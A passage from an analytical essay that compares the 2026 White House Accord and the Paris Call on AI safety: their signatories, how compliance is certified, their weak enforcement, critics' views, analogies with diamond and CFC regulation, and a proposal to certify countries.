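Official lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also lists four civil society organisations, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded.

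The Canadian list is probably right about the governments. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that the Japanese government took part in the meeting but decided not to join the document. The nine governments on the Dutch list are also exactly France and the eight whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Dutch officials may therefore have listed the leaders who took part instead of those who signed. Six governments and nine companies appear on both lists.

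Neither the United States nor China has signed the Paris Call. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers have not signed either, though the Call remains open to new signatories. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call.

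The most serious gap is that the United States did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based there, and American authorities have the most direct power to inspect them. The governments that signed can regulate what these companies sell in their own markets, but they have much less control over training and testing in the United States.

### Six questions

Earlier industry-backed agreements mostly succeeded or failed on a few points that anyone can look up. The table lists answers to six questions about the two AI agreements.

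| Question | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| What is in scope? | The companies' models, including how they access outside systems | "Frontier models", without a definition |
| Who certifies compliance? | A committee of each company's own board reviews it | Nobody, unless national law provides for it |
| Who chooses and pays the checker? | The company hires the auditor | Left open |
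| Who can punish or expel? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can tighten the rules? | Apparently the White House and the companies together | Left open |
| Did it displace a stricter law? | Possibly, but there is no direct evidence | Probably not |

The Paris Call does not define "frontier model", which could excuse several signatories from its main duties. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for videos with artificial presenters, while Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have trained. Such companies could sign without developing anything they would call a frontier model. The Accord's scope is also uneven, since its milestones concern models, while Nvidia earns most of its money from chips.

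The closest thing to certification in the Call is the signatories' promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. In the European Union, companies must already obey the AI Act, so the promise mostly repeats a legal duty. In a country with no such standards, signatories have nothing to comply with until the government writes some. The clause could still gain force later, because signatories will find it harder to object in principle when a government adopts a standard.

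The Accord's board committee may be independent of management, but its members are still directors of the company whose conduct they review. The external auditor adds an outside check, so the company is not only certifying itself. But the company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient that auditors in Gujarat had before the experiment.

Some of the Gujarat changes could work here. A second team could repeat a random sample of tests on the same model, which would be easier than reviewing a company's internal controls a second time. With the Call's standard format, that team would know exactly how the first evaluator had run each test. But the signatories in Paris promised to support outside evaluators only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A promise tied to existing practice requires little change.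 Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, when they pledged to admit evaluators into their offices.

Neither agreement gives anyone the power to punish or expel a signatory. The US administration could still pressure a company, for example through government contracts, but the December milestones do not attach any such consequence to a missed deadline. A company that falsely claimed to comply might also break laws against misleading customers or investors, which gives companies a reason to word their claims carefully but does not oblige them to keep their commitments.

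Both agreements may be easier to change than the Kimberley Process. Officials and companies added deadlines to the Accord about two months after they signed it. The Call has no amendment procedure, so no signatory has a formal veto, and a few could agree on stricter terms among themselves. But nobody has to reconsider either text when models change. Companies also help set the dates for their own obligations under the Accord, and no campaigners took part in the December meeting, for which the White House listed only officials and companies.

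### Was a law displaced?

The charge of pre-empting legislation is more plausible against the Accord than against the Call. The companies signed the Accord while legislation was pending in Congress, three weeks after OpenAI asked for mandatory rules. Its signatories include most of the best-known American developers, so legislators may feel less need to act.

But the comparison with cocoa is limited, because the senator who bargained with the chocolate companies was threatening them with a law, while the president who sponsored the Accord already opposed binding rules. The AI companies may not have needed to sign anything to avoid a law. The evidence that the Accord pre-empted legislation would be stronger if a legislator abandoned a bill because of it, or a company cited it as a reason to oppose one. State laws in California and New York remain in place.

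In France, a stricter cybersecurity law had already stalled before the Paris meeting. Clubic reports that France was due to adopt the European rules by October 2024. The European Commission took France to court over the delay in July 2026, and in October the National Assembly's leaders removed the bill from the agenda again, the day before a scheduled debate. The bill would require some 15,000 organisations to follow cybersecurity rules and give a warning within 24 hours of an incident. The most critical organisations could face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Members of parliament had extended the bill to software publishers, which might include some AI developers.

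When the French government used the Paris Call to ask the world for early warnings of AI incidents, its own parliament had not yet approved a bill requiring cyberattacks to be reported. The bill's delay began two years before the Call, so the Call cannot have caused it. Unlike the bill, the Call sets no deadline for sharing "timely" information and no penalty for withholding it.

### Supporters and critics

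The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to unite AI companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. This overstates its novelty, since the Call cites the earlier Seoul commitments. Its more original elements are the shared repository and the shutdown promise, which also covers training.

Supporters make a better case for starting with common measurements. Governments and companies could not realistically have agreed in one day on how much risk is acceptable, but they may agree on how to run and report a test. Such standards sometimes work without penalties because everyone benefits from using them. The argument is weaker for results that would embarrass a developer, because that developer gains by leaving them out.

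CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked effective enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Two developers could therefore get the same worrying result from the same test, and one could withhold its model while the other released it, without either breaking its promises.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, supported everything in the text but told Global News that it would never work without regulators following up. His objection is well founded for the commitments that cost money or delay a release, but less persuasive for the repository, which could be useful even if only some developers contributed.

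Japan hesitated for a different reason. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that governments could make advanced AI safe in various ways and should keep discussing how to supervise it while encouraging innovation. Her chief cabinet secretary said the next day that Japan should not commit to a particular approach yet. If even a voluntary text without penalties was too specific for Japan, governments are far from agreeing on a binding one.

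The critics do not show that companies weakened either agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly asked for more than they signed. That is some evidence against capture by those two, although firms can ask for strict rules in public and oppose them in private. Companies would be expected to request phrases such as "where appropriate", but cautious governments request them too. An earlier draft of the Call with firmer duties, and a record of who objected to them, would be better evidence of capture.

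### How AI differs from diamonds

AI should be easier to regulate than diamonds in some respects. Only a small number of companies can afford to train the most capable models, while thousands of diggers and dealers handle rough stones. Governments could track CFC production because it was also limited to a small number of companies. Inspectors can also test a model for dangerous abilities, whereas nobody can tell from a polished diamond whether a rebel army sold it. The tests are far from perfect, and Anthropic's results on biological weapons, for example, were ambiguous.

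Other differences make AI harder to regulate than diamonds. Diamonds have to be carried across borders, where customs can check them, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and send them abroad online. A diamond also stays the same after certification, while developers keep updating their models, so a certificate issued in January might be out of date by March.

The Kimberley Process checks diamonds when a country exports them. An equivalent check on AI models when they are sold would come too late for some risks, because agents can cause damage while the developer is still testing them. Regulators would have to supervise what happens inside the company, and developers and governments may resist that more than they resist the inspection of a parcel.

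High participation is also less reassuring in AI than in the diamond trade, because a single failure can do more harm. A certification scheme that keeps out 95% of conflict diamonds has largely succeeded, since rebels lose most of their income. But if 19 of 20 AI developers control their agents properly, the last one might still cause a disaster.

Customers put pressure on the diamond and AI industries in different ways. Diamonds are a luxury, and the fear of a boycott helped persuade the trade to negotiate. Businesses that depend on AI for their daily work cannot stop using it as easily. They can switch to a safer developer, but only if they can tell which one is safer, so comparable test results would help them more than a shared label.

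The closest resemblance may be that governments have a stake in the industries they check. Zimbabwe's government partly owned the diamond mines whose exports it certified. Canada's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before Canada and Cohere signed the Paris Call, according to Global News. A government with that much money in a developer has a financial reason to hope that the developer passes its tests. Countries that see AI as a matter of national power have a similar reason even if they own no shares. Canada has not been accused of brutality or smuggling, and the investment does not show that it would protect Cohere from a strict rule.

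### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much stronger arrangement. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies or individual models, for meeting minimum standards in how they oversee AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

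The import ban resembles the Kimberley rule that members may trade rough diamonds only with other members. It would add a penalty that both 2026 agreements lack, and it would affect countries that had never signed. It would also give companies a commercial reason to lobby their own governments for adequate laws. Anthropic's models, for example, would be uncertified if American oversight fell short, however carefully the company behaved.

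For the same reason, the plan could hardly start with only the six governments that signed in Paris. If the United States stayed out, those governments would have to ban models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the companies that had just signed with them. Their own businesses would lose access to many of the best systems, while American developers would keep their largest market. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked partly because the main CFC-producing countries had joined. A certification scheme for AI would probably need the United States from the start, and China soon after.

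The bans also differ in how easily customs officers could enforce them. Advanced chips are physical goods from a few manufacturers, so governments can count and trace them, although smugglers will still try to evade the controls. Customs officers would find it much harder to tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design part of a car. Members might have to rely on the car maker's own declaration, which would bring back self-certification, as the System of Warranties did for polished diamonds. A narrower ban, covering only the models and the services that run on them, would be easier to check.

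Certification would give governments a powerful penalty, but only if they were willing to use it. The Kimberley Process used its penalty against the Republic of Congo but not against Zimbabwe, and an AI organisation would face far more pressure if it considered decertifying the United States or China. Trager and colleagues model their proposal partly on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, and the shipping agency's delayed carbon price shows how much a determined group of governments can slow such a body. Before admitting a country, the AI organisation would need inspectors to check whether it enforced its rules. It would also need a voting rule that denied a veto to the country under review.
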